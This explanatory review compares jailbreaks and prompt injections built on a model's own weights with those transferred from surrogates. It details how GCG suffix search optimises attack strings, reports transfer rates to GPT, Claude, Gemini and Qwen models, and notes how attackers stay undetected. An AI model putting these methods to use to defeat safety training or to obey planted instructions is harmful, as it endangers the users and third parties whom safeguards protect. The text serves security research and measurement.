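# Attacking a language model with its exact weights or with a surrogate: how well attacks transfer and what the weights add

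## What is being compared, and how is success counted?

Developers train the large language models they deploy to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. An adversarial attack is an input designed to get around that training, or to make the model follow instructions its user never gave. An attacker who has a copy of the deployed model can work on it in private until an attack succeeds. An attacker without a copy can develop the attack on a publicly downloadable model and hope it also works on the deployed one. Researchers say an attack transfers when it works on a model other than the one it was developed on. The better attacks transfer, the less an attacker gains from stealing a copy of the deployed model.

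### What a model consists of

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes the model as a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over possible continuations. In practice, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At any temperature above zero, the model can refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next.

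The weights are the learned numbers that turn the input into those probabilities. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes a neural network as a chain of functions, each with its own weights and each passing its output to the next. Training compares the network's output with the correct one and adjusts the weights to shrink the error. It uses gradients, which give, for each weight, how quickly and in which direction the error would change if that weight increased slightly. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and use the same kind of calculation to find which change to the *input* would push the output towards what the attacker wants.

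Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with enough hardware can run, inspect and alter these open-weight models, which include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers use the model through a programming interface (an API) that takes in text and returns text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Someone who steals a closed model's weights has the same technical access as someone who downloads an open model.

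### Three routes to a target

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) separates the routes by what the attacker has to hold:

- **The target's own weights.** The attacker runs an exact replica of the target and optimises the attack on it directly. This is white-box access.
- **A surrogate.** The attacker has full access to a different model, builds the attack there and sends it to the target unchanged. The surrogate may be a stranger to the target or a near-replica, such as an earlier version or a smaller sibling.
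- **Queries only.** The attacker sends inputs to the target, looks at the outputs and adjusts. This is black-box access. It needs no weights at all, but it usually takes many queries, and the owner may be watching them.

Real attackers can mix these. Someone with a surrogate and an API account can build the attack offline, then use a few queries to check whether it works.

Security catalogues list full model access as an asset to attackers mostly because it helps them work in secret. MITRE points out that an attacker with a copy can build and verify an attack offline, where the owner is unlikely to notice, and then choose when to use it. OWASP's *LLM10*, the model theft entry in the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's widely used list of risks, makes the same point about experimenting undetected before a prompt injection. *Model Extraction*, a guide entry from the American research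 institute RAND, compares stolen models to "training ranges". These advantages would hold even if attacks built on the copy succeeded no more often. MITRE also describes examples optimised on the target itself as "most effective" against it, but files that entry under predictive AI, not generative AI. Its entry on language-model jailbreaks calls optimisation viable both with and without the weights and does not rank the two, so the size of the advantage for language models has to be established by experiment.

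### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. The attacker is the user, and the attack succeeds if the model produces the forbidden content. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the model reads while working for someone else. The attack succeeds if the model follows those instructions instead of its user's, for instance by sending a file to the wrong address. The planted task may involve nothing that safety training would teach the model to refuse.

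MITRE's definitions are slightly different. Its entry on prompt injection also covers hostile instructions that a user types in directly, and its entry on jailbreaks includes altering the weights to remove refusals. But altering a private copy does not change the deployed model, so it provides no evidence about transfer. The difference that matters for measurement is what counts as a success, because a success rate for prompt injection cannot be converted into one for jailbreaks.

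### Where the idea of transfer comes from

Researchers first saw attacks transfer between image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that almost imperceptible changes to a picture's pixels could make a network misread it, and that a separately trained network often misread the same altered picture. They altered pictures to fool each of six digit classifiers, increasing the distortion until the source classifier got every picture wrong. When they tested those pictures on the other classifiers, error rates ranged from 2% to 87.1%. Papernot, Jha and colleagues used transfer to attack a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. They queried it for labels, trained a substitute on those labels, and altered inputs to fool the substitute. The hosted classifier got 84.24% of the altered inputs wrong. In *Transferability in Machine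 Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) did the same to classifiers hosted by Amazon (96.19%) and Google (88.94%), with only 800 queries per target. All these classifiers chose from a fixed set of labels, and any wrong label counted as a success. A jailbreak has to produce a particular kind of long answer, so these rates don't indicate how well jailbreaks transfer between language models.

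### Retention and the gain from exact weights

The usual measure for language models is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which a specified judge decides that the attack achieved its aim. Here, s(A→B) is the success on model B of attacks built on model A, so s(A→A) is the success of attacks on the model they were built on.

Retention = s(A→B) / s(A→A)

Gain from exact weights = s(T→T) − the largest s(S→T) over available surrogates S

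Retention measures how much of an attack's success on model A, where it was developed, carries over to model B. It can be high even for a useless attack (success rates of 10% on A and 9% on B give a retention of 90%), and it can exceed 100% if B is easier to attack than A. The gain is how many percentage points higher the success rate on the target T is when the attacker uses T's own weights instead of the best substitute. It is only meaningful if both attacks use the same search method, computing time and number of tries.

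The word "largest" does a lot of work here. Take an invented target T on which attacks built with its own weights succeed 80% of the time. Four surrogates are available:

| Attack built on | Success on T |
|---|---|
| T itself | 80% |
| Surrogate 1, unrelated | 5% |
| Surrogate 2, unrelated | 10% |
| Surrogate 3, unrelated | 15% |
| Surrogate 4, a sibling of T | 70% |

The exact weights add 55 points over the average surrogate, which reaches 25%, but only 10 points over Surrogate 4. A study that reports average transfer between models can therefore be accurate and still greatly overstate what an attacker would gain by stealing the weights. Attackers don't always know in advance which surrogate is best, and for one who has to guess, the weights add somewhere between 10 and 55 points.

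The same pattern appears in older digit classifiers. For one of the linear classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues tested, attacks built on the classifier itself caused 100% error, while attacks built on five other models caused 87.1%, 71.9%, 38.2%, 28.9% and 23.4%. The exact weights therefore add about 50 points over the average surrogate, but about 13 over the best one. Effort was not equal, because the best surrogate's images had larger distortions, though random noise of the same size caused only 5.0% error. In the opposite direction, attacks built on the linear classifier caused 11.7% error in its best surrogate. Because transfer can differ this much by direction, a measurement of s(A→B) can't stand in for s(B→A).

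### What moves a success rate

Early studies used keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models and scored the responses in several ways. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong scored 96.0% under keyword matching but 2.7% under a judge model that followed the StrongREJECT rubric, which gives refusals zero and grades other answers on how specific and convincing they are. In 31 of 50 responses that they checked by hand, the model had only translated the request back into English, which explains part of the gap.

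Better judges still make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human labels. On a set of 330 responses without outright refusals, the judge from the JailbreakBench test suite had a precision of 64.7%, so over a third of the successes it reported were failures according to the human labels. The most accurate judge, JADES, counted 3.9% of the failures in that set as successes.

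These errors do not wash out of the comparison. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the relation:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. A lenient judge makes transfer look better than it is. Suppose attacks built on T's own weights succeed 80% of the time and attacks from the best surrogate 10%, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. The measured rates will be 74% and 18%, which shrinks the gain from 70 points to 56. If the surrogate's attacks also succeed 80% of the time on the surrogate itself, their retention appears to nearly double, from 12.5% to 24%.

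Retention has another weakness: it compares results on two different models, and a judge may err differently on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge that is 80% accurate on each of two equally vulnerable systems gives attack success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other. The gain is less prone to this problem because it compares results on the same target.

**The number of tries.** An ASR usually counts requests, and many studies count a request as a success if any one of several attempts gets through. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, that comes to about 60% after 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B the same 50 harmful requests 100 times each with no attack whatever. Single tries had produced no successes, but with 100 tries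 the StrongREJECT-style judge found at least one for half the requests. (Their own informal reading put it at 42%.)

Unequal numbers of attempts have made some published comparisons misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a 2023 paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method that uses a model's gradients to find attack strings. The paper used the best of 392 responses per request for its own method but only one response per request for GCG.

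Allowing more tries can raise or lower the measured gain from exact weights. Suppose an attack built on the target's weights works 30% of the time on any request, and the best surrogate's attack works 5% of the time. With one try, the gain is 25 percentage points. With ten, it is 57 points, because the stronger attack nearly always succeeds by then while the weaker one succeeds 40% of the time. With fifty, it falls to about 8 points, because both nearly always succeed. Real results will be less regular, since requests differ in difficulty and attempts are not independent, but a gain reported without the number of tries means very little. Angell and colleagues handle this by sampling ten responses to each prompt and reporting the mean score, which they call the strength of a jailbreak, separately from the maximum, which they call its success.

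**Which attacks are tested.** Some studies test on the target only the attacks that already worked on the source. Suppose that, of attacks on 100 requests, 40 succeed on source A, 25 on target B, and 20 on both. Success on B is 25% over all the requests and 50% over those that worked on A. Retention, the success rate on B divided by the rate on A, is 25/40, or 62.5%. All three figures are correct, and people have called all three "transfer". Only the 25% belongs in the formula for the gain, because a request for which the attacker can't build a working attack still counts as a failure. Image studies mostly avoided this ambiguity by tuning attacks until nearly all of them worked on the source, but attacks on language models often fail there.

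### The missing number for closed models

An outsider can measure s(S→T) for a closed model by building attacks on surrogates and sending them to it, but cannot measure s(T→T). As Papernot, Jha and colleagues explain, evaluating a network's functions and their gradients requires knowing its architecture and parameters. Only the developer, or someone who has stolen the model, has those. Attacking the closed model through queries doesn't measure s(T→T) either, because those attacks don't use its weights.

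Outsiders can set an upper limit on how much a closed model's exact weights would add to an attack's success rate. Success cannot exceed 100%, so if the best surrogate reaches 60%, the exact weights can add at most 40 percentage points. Outsiders cannot set a similar lower limit, because the gain could be near zero, or even negative if the search on the target's own weights gets stuck where a surrogate's attack succeeds. To measure the gain, researchers have to use an open-weight model as the target, build attacks on its own weights and on surrogates, and compare the success rates. Applying the result to a closed model assumes that the two models would respond to attacks in much the same way.

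## How are weights turned into an attack string, and what transferred in 2023?

Until 2023, people wrote most working jailbreaks by hand. Researchers had tried to generate them automatically, with little success against models trained to refuse. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented a search method that worked, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It adds a suffix to the user's unchanged request, a string of mostly meaningless tokens that it improves one token at a time. The search runs on a model whose weights the attacker has, but some of the strings also worked on ChatGPT and other closed models.

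### Scoring a string

To compare two suffixes, the search needs a score for each. GCG's score, called the loss, depends on how likely the model is to begin its answer by agreeing. For each request, the researchers choose a target opening, such as "Sure" followed by a restatement of the request. If x is the whole input, including the suffix, and y₁ to y_H are the tokens of the target opening, then

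L(x) = −log [ p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_{H−1}) ]

Each factor is the probability the model gives to one token of the opening, given the input and the tokens before it. Suppose the opening has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product is 0.04, so the loss is 3.2. If a change to the suffix raises the probabilities to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the product becomes 0.162 and the loss falls to 1.8. A lower loss means the model is more likely to open with agreement.

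The researchers targeted an agreeing opening rather than a complete harmful answer because any request has many possible answers, and a target written for one request can't be reused for the next. An agreeing opening looks much the same for every request. It is often enough, because each token of an answer depends on the ones before it, and an answer that begins with agreement tends to continue with the requested content. The target also restates the request, because if it were "Sure" alone, the search might settle on a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke. Even with the restatement, the loss only approximates the attacker's goal, since an answer can open with agreement and still be useless.

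### Choosing which token to change

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix allows about 640,000 single-token swaps, and the search needs hundreds of swaps in a row, so trying every option at each step would take far too long. GCG uses the gradient to reduce the number of swaps it has to test.

A token can be written as a one-hot vector, which is a list with one entry for each item in the vocabulary, all 0 except for a 1 at the token in use. The model's arithmetic also works with fractions, so one can calculate how the loss would change if another token's entry rose slightly above 0. One backward pass through the network gives this figure for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the suffix. The tokens with the most negative figures are the most promising replacements.

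The top-ranked tokens are only promising candidates, because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and replacing a whole token is a large one. A token can rank near the top and still make the loss worse. GCG therefore uses the ranking only to shortlist tokens for each position. It picks a few hundred swaps at random from the shortlists, runs the model on each resulting string to find its actual loss, and keeps the string with the lowest loss. Then it calculates a new gradient and repeats the process. The method is greedy because it takes the best single swap it tested at each step, without looking ahead to combinations of swaps.

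### Several requests and several models

A string found this way may work for only one request on one model. To find a suffix that works more widely, GCG adds up the losses and looks for swaps that lower the total:

L_total(s) = Σₘ Σᵣ Lₘ(xᵣ + s)

Here s is the suffix, xᵣ is one of the requests, and Lₘ is the loss on one of the models. The search starts with one request and adds the next when the suffix works on all the requests so far. Zou and colleagues found that this worked better than starting with all the requests at once.

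Adding up gradients from different models is simple if the models share a vocabulary, because each gradient entry then refers to the same token in every model. The researchers used Vicuna and Guanaco, two sets of chat models that other groups had made by training Meta's LLaMA further. The finished suffix is text, so an attacker can send it to any model, including one that splits text into tokens differently.

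A suffix that exploits a quirk of one model will do badly on the others, so the summed loss favours suffixes that exploit something the source models have in common. Researchers had already used this idea with image classifiers, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends building transfer attacks against a group of source models for the same reason. But the target may not share what the source models have in common. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warns that whether an attack transfers depends heavily on how similar the source and the target are.

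### Which steps need the weights

Only the gradient requires the weights. To calculate the loss and choose the string with the lowest one, an attacker needs just the probabilities of the tokens in the target opening, and some APIs return probabilities for the most likely tokens. An attacker without the weights can therefore run a cruder version of the search directly on the target model. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) reports suffixes developed on GPT-4 using the probabilities its API returned, some of which also worked on Claude.

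So a copy gives the attacker the shortlist and the freedom to run the model as often as they like. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, a full run for one request scored about 256,000 candidate strings. On private hardware, the main constraint is time. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) puts a 500-step run at about 12 hours on two data-centre graphics chips.

### Success on the model the string was built for

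Zou and colleagues wrote a test set called AdvBench, which includes 500 harmful requests, and counted a success when the model made a reasonable attempt to do what the request asked. They attacked two open models with the models' own weights:

| Attack built on the model's own weights | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| A separate string for each of 100 requests | 99% | 56% |
| One string for 25 requests, tested on those 25 | 100% | 88% |
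| The same string, tested on 100 new requests | 98% | 84% |

The attacks on Vicuna almost always succeeded. The Llama-2 results are stranger, because a single string for all requests did much better than strings tailored to individual ones. The paper doesn't explain why. Part of the difference may be that the two tests used different requests and that a search over 25 requests does more computing at each step. Having to work on many requests may also keep the search from getting stuck on strings that suit only one. The 56% success rate for tailored strings was clearly not the most an attacker could achieve with Llama-2's weights.

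A comparison with AutoPrompt, an older search method, supports the same conclusion. Both methods rank swaps by gradient, but AutoPrompt decides in advance which position in the string to change, while GCG compares swaps at all positions. With the same weights and the same number of candidates per step, a single AutoPrompt string succeeded on 35% of new requests to Llama-2, compared with 84% for GCG. The success rate of an attack using a model's own weights therefore depends partly on the search method, and a study that uses a poor one can understate how much the weights help an attacker.

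### Success on models the string was not built for

To test transfer, the researchers optimised three suffixes, each on the same 25 requests. They built two on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together, from different random starts, and the third on those two models plus Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-13B. They then tried the suffixes on 388 other requests. The closed targets were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1 (in its smaller "Instant" version) and Claude 2, and Google's PaLM-2.

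| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| A plain instruction to start by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The better of two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
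| Any of these four suffixes succeeds | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The fairest comparison with the attacks on open models is between single suffixes tested on new requests. A suffix built on Vicuna-7B succeeded 98% of the time on that same model. The better of the two suffixes built on the Vicuna pair succeeded about 34% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 2.6% on Claude 1 and never on Claude 2. The success rate on the OpenAI models was therefore roughly 35% of the rate on Vicuna-7B.

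GPT-4 may be harder to attack than Vicuna even for someone who has its weights, as Llama-2 was, so the 64-point drop from Vicuna to GPT-4 doesn't measure how much GPT-4's weights would help an attacker. For closed models, the table gives only an upper bound on what the weights could add. Four suffixes together already succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, so its exact weights could have added at most 13.4 points. For Claude 2 the upper bound was 98 points, which is too high to be informative.

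The attacks also worked on most open models they were not built on. Strings built on Vicuna-7B alone worked nearly every time on the larger Vicuna models. Suffixes built on the full source set had success rates close to 100% on several other open models, though markedly lower on ChatGLM-6B. Some of these high rates are weak evidence of transfer. On Pythia-12B, for example, simply instructing the model to start by agreeing also worked nearly every time, so the suffixes could add little.

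### How far to trust the table

The 86.6% rate for GPT-3.5 became one of the paper's best-known results, but the attacker had four tries per request. With one suffix of normal length, the best rate on GPT-3.5 was 47.4%. Even the row for Vicuna alone involves some selection, because the researchers tested two suffixes and reported the better one.

PaLM-2 had more chances to fail than the other models. The researchers ran the GPT and Claude models at temperature zero, so each input gave one fixed answer. For PaLM-2 they used a high temperature, took eight completions and counted a success if any of them complied. If all requests were equally difficult and the completions independent, a 31.7% success rate over eight completions would mean a rate under 5% per completion. Requests vary in difficulty, so that figure is only a rough guide, but PaLM-2's column isn't comparable with the others. In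 the bottom row of that column, the attacker had up to 32 chances per request.

GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of the requests when nobody attacked it, and with 13.1% when the request told it to start by agreeing. The better Vicuna suffix therefore raised compliance by 21 points over an instruction that anyone could type, and the joined suffix raised it by only 11. Joining the suffixes raised compliance a lot on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often responded to the long string by asking what the user meant.

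The paper is also inconsistent about its main results. One passage gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, but the table has 86.6% and 46.9%. According to that passage, suffixes built on the two Vicuna models achieved those rates, but the table shows rates that high only when the Guanaco suffix is included. The introduction gives "up to 84%" for the two GPT models. The difference for GPT-4 matters because it determines whether the attack worked on more than half of the requests.

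The published success rates are also in doubt because it is unclear how the researchers judged success. They describe a standard that may need human judgement, but *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* calls their judge rule-based. If fixed rules produced the rates, some answers that gave no real help probably counted as successes because they avoided the usual refusal phrases.

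Even so, the transfer was real. Claude 1 complied with none of the 388 requests in either baseline, but with 37.6% of them when a single suffix built on other companies' models was added. A lenient judge could have inflated that number, but leniency could explain the whole effect only if the judge was lenient just when the suffix was present.

Another experiment suggests that an attacker who already has suffixes from a surrogate may need little else. One of the researchers reworded by hand the requests on which the suffixes had failed against GPT-3.5, spending at most 30 seconds on each. Nearly all of them then succeeded. This took a few queries and no access to GPT-3.5's weights.

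### Did ChatGPT's outputs carry the attack across?

Zou and colleagues suspected that the high success rates on OpenAI's models had to do with how Vicuna was made. The Vicuna Team (2023) had trained LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, so Vicuna was a rough imitation of ChatGPT. Image researchers already knew that attacks transfer better between a model and its imitation than between unrelated models. If the same holds for language models, Vicuna was an unusually good surrogate for GPT-3.5, and the results overstate how well attacks transfer in general.

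The row for Vicuna alone fits this explanation quite well, with about 34% success on both OpenAI models and almost none on Anthropic's. The PaLM-2 result fits less well, because the Vicuna suffix reached 31.7% there even though Vicuna wasn't trained on PaLM-2's outputs. The eight completions make it hard to say how much this counts against the explanation.

Guanaco is harder to reconcile with the theory. *QLoRA* (2023), which introduced Guanaco, describes Vicuna as a distillation of OpenAI's models but says that Guanaco's training data came from a project whose guidelines forbade the use of GPT models. Some contributors may have ignored the guidelines. Adding Guanaco to the source models raised the suffix's success rate from 34.3% to 47.4% on GPT-3.5 and from 2.6% to 37.6% on Claude 1. It should not have helped much if imitation of ChatGPT were the only reason the attacks transferred.

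Those increases might come from using four source models instead of two, regardless of their training data, since a suffix that works on four models has to depend less on the quirks of any one. They might also be due to chance, because the comparison uses three suffixes in total, and two searches that differ only in their random start can produce quite different strings. On GPT-4, the suffix built on both sets of models did slightly worse.

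Claude's low rates have other possible explanations. Claude 2 may have been better trained to refuse, in which case attacks built on a model trained on Claude's outputs would also have worked poorly against it. Zou and colleagues also noticed that Claude's chat interface seemed to filter out some requests before they reached the model, though they did not find this filter in the API.

A direct test would be to train one copy of an open model on ChatGPT's outputs and another on Claude's, then check whether each copy produces better attacks on the model it imitates. Zou and colleagues proposed a similar test, and researchers have since distilled surrogates deliberately to study transfer. Based on the 2023 table alone, training on ChatGPT's outputs is a plausible reason for the gap between OpenAI's models and Anthropic's, but it can't explain all the transfer. Zou and colleagues thought some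 transfer might be normal between any language models trained on similar text.

### Could more optimisation hurt transfer?

A longer search keeps improving the string on the source model, at least for a while. The string's success on other models may not improve as much, and past some point it might fall. After 500 steps, Zou and colleagues kept the suffix with the lowest loss on the source models, which isn't necessarily the one that transfers best.

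The reason would be overfitting. Early in the search, some token swaps may make many models more likely to agree, perhaps because they work as rough instructions. One published string contains a readable fragment about how to begin the answer. If those swaps run out, the search can still lower the loss by exploiting details of the source model's weights that no other model shares. These later swaps could also replace tokens that were useful on other models. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) gives the same reason for the limited success of many transfer attacks on image classifiers.

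Overfitting of this kind only matters to an attacker who is using a surrogate. The loss on the surrogate could keep falling after transfer had begun to suffer, so the attacker would have to test strings on the target to know when to stop. An attacker with an exact replica can let the search run to the end, because whatever improves the string on the replica improves it on the target's weights too. A study that runs both searches for the same large number of steps may therefore take the surrogate's string long after it transferred best, and exaggerate the gain from exact weights. A fairer study would give both attackers the same maximum budget and let the one with the surrogate stop early.

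### What has happened to these results since

The 2023 test can no longer be repeated on most of the same closed models, and soon it won't be possible on any of them. Anthropic retired Claude 1 and Claude Instant in November 2024 and Claude 2 in July 2025, according to its *model deprecations* page. OpenAI shut down the tested version of GPT-4 in March 2026 and will shut down the last versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on October 23, 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. Zou and colleagues warned the companies before publishing and expected the exact strings in the paper to stop working.

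Doubts about the method appeared within months. In October 2023, *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* reported that suffixes built on Vicuna-7B worked well on that model but much less often on others. Later tests on OpenAI's models also found lower rates, including 15.5% on GPT-3.5 and 17.0% on GPT-4 in *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025). Both rates are less than half of what a single Vicuna suffix achieved in 2023. But in the 2025 study, GCG also succeeded only 9.0% of the time on Llama-2, far below the rates that Zou and colleagues reported with Llama-2's own weights. The low transfer could therefore be due to a weak search as easily as to improvements in the target models.

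## How far does the success of optimised strings fall between model families?

In the 2023 results, the suffixes worked better on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2, but it is unclear whether this was because GPT-3.5 was more similar to the source models or because it was easier to attack. Later studies have tested many more pairs of models, but most of them have the same ambiguity.

The most useful recent test compares transfer within the source model's family with transfer to other families. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used GCG to build prompt injections on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, a small open model, then replayed them unchanged on three larger Qwen3 models and four closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

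### Replaying injections from Qwen3-4B

The researchers ran their tests in AgentDojo, a simulated environment for agents, which are models that can use tools such as email, calendars and bank accounts. The agent gets an ordinary task from its user, such as finding out who else is coming to an event, and comes across the injection in a calendar entry, email or file. AgentDojo's software then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal, such as sending a message to a certain address. This avoids the errors that judge models make when they score jailbreaks.

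Each injection stated the attacker's goal in plain English, with 15 optimised tokens before it and 15 after. The researchers used GCG to search for tokens that made the model more likely to announce that it would carry out the goal. For single-task attacks, they ran a separate search for each combination of user task and attacker's goal. For universal attacks, they searched for one set of tokens that worked across 18 combinations and that an attacker could wrap around any goal.

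| Target | Single-task success | Retention | Universal success | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 100% | 47.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 40% | 36.0% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 40% | 29.6% | 62% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 35% | 22.3% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 3% | 7.7% | 16% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% each | under 4% | under 2% each | under 5% |

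The source rates are high because the researchers replayed only injections that had already worked on Qwen3-4B, using 20 task combinations. On their full set of 80 combinations, single-task attacks succeeded 23.0% of the time on Qwen3-4B and universal attacks 24.1%. An attacker who needs a particular task to succeed would therefore have a lower success rate than those in the table. If retention were the same across all 80 combinations, single-task attacks would succeed about 9% of the time on Qwen3-32B and universal attacks about 18%.

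The selection could also make retention look lower than it is. The agent's behaviour varies between runs, so some injections will have passed the selection partly by luck. If the 61.3% comes from the same runs the researchers used for selection, it overstates how reliably the injections worked on Qwen3-4B.

However, some of the apparent transfer within the Qwen3 family may just be larger models obeying a plain instruction. Each injection states the attacker's goal in plain English, so it can succeed even if the optimised tokens do nothing. On Qwen3-4B, the plain instruction alone succeeded about 25% of the time in AgentDojo's Slack tasks and about 20% in its banking tasks, but almost never in the other two settings. Hofer and colleagues give no such baseline for the larger Qwen3 models.

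Universal attacks did worse than single-task attacks on the source model but better on every larger Qwen3 model. This may be because a search over 18 situations can't rely on the details of any one of them. But the researchers ran the universal search only four times, so these results come from at most four sets of tokens.

### Is the gap really about families?

Hofer and colleagues conclude that the gap depends on the model family and not just on size. There is good evidence that size isn't the whole explanation, since the attacks still succeeded at least a quarter of the time on Qwen3-235B, which has almost 60 times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B.

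The evidence that model family explains the drop is weaker, because all the targets outside the Qwen3 family were closed commercial models, whose developers may have trained them harder to ignore planted instructions. GPT-5 often responded to an injection by asking for more details, which stopped the attack whatever its source. Even attacks that another model had refined by querying GPT-5 directly succeeded less than 5% of the time. Strings optimised on any surrogate would probably have done badly against such a target, and strings optimised on GPT-5's own weights might have too.

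Separating the two explanations would require targets from other families that are about as easy to attack as the larger Qwen3 models. The study included Google's Gemma3-4B, but the researchers left it out of the replay. They also used only one source model, and note that searching over several might produce strings that transfer between families more often.

### Which models resisted the 2023 method

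Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found that some open models resisted transferred strings almost completely. They repeated the GCG searches of Zou and colleagues on three sets of source models: Vicuna-7B alone, Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, and those two plus the two Guanaco models. They optimised three strings on each set and tested them on 13 open models.

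Their scoring was stricter than the 2023 scoring. Llama-Guard, a model Meta trained to recognise harmful content, labelled each answer. They then subtracted the success rate on the same requests without any string, so a model that complies with everything would show no effect. The test favoured the attacker in one respect, because it used the same 25 requests that the strings were optimised on.

Some strings carried over to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of a model called Starling-7B, the average increase was zero.

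The models that resisted had all gone through safety training with preference optimisation, which rewards a model for giving answers that people or a scoring model prefer. Most of the other models had learned to refuse only through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

Meade and colleagues then found that a model can learn to imitate another's refusals without acquiring its resistance to optimised strings. They trained the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, partly on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The resulting model refused ordinary harmful requests almost as reliably as Llama-2-7B-Chat, giving harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of requests across five test sets, compared with 0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. But GCG strings optimised on the imitating model began working within the first few steps of the search, while Llama-2-7B-Chat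 was much harder to break.

Preference optimisation doesn't fully explain which models resist transferred strings. OpenChat-3.5-7B resisted them without it. GPT-3.5 had been through it, yet Meade and colleagues reproduced the 2023 transfer to that model, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. They claimed only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable strings for the resistant models, not that none exist. The journal version has a milder title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025).

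The resistant models also largely resisted strings optimised on their own weights. Three strings optimised on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 points. Strings optimised on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on the 13B model and vice versa. These failures do not necessarily contradict the transfer that Hofer and colleagues found within the Qwen3 family, because a string that barely works on its own model has little success to transfer, and Hofer and colleagues had removed such strings before testing.

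The increase was probably only 4 points because the search was too weak, not because Llama-2-13B-Chat's exact weights are almost useless to an attacker. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same model's weights with a newer search method and succeeded on 67% of requests. However, it optimised a separate string for each request, which is easier than finding one string for 25.

### A stronger search that mostly helped against GPT-3.5

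Like GCG, TAO-Attack rewards an agreeing opening, but it also penalises refusals that follow the opening. Once the model reliably produces the opening, the search penalises inadequate answers that follow it, so that it moves on to strings that produce different answers.

This method succeeded on every test request to Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B when it used the target's own weights. To test transfer, Xu and colleagues optimised one suffix on Vicuna-7B and sent it to four closed models. They did the same with GCG and I-GCG, an improved version of GCG from other researchers.

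| Search method, run on Vicuna-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 30% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| I-GCG | 30% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| TAO-Attack | 82% | 8% | 6% | 4% |

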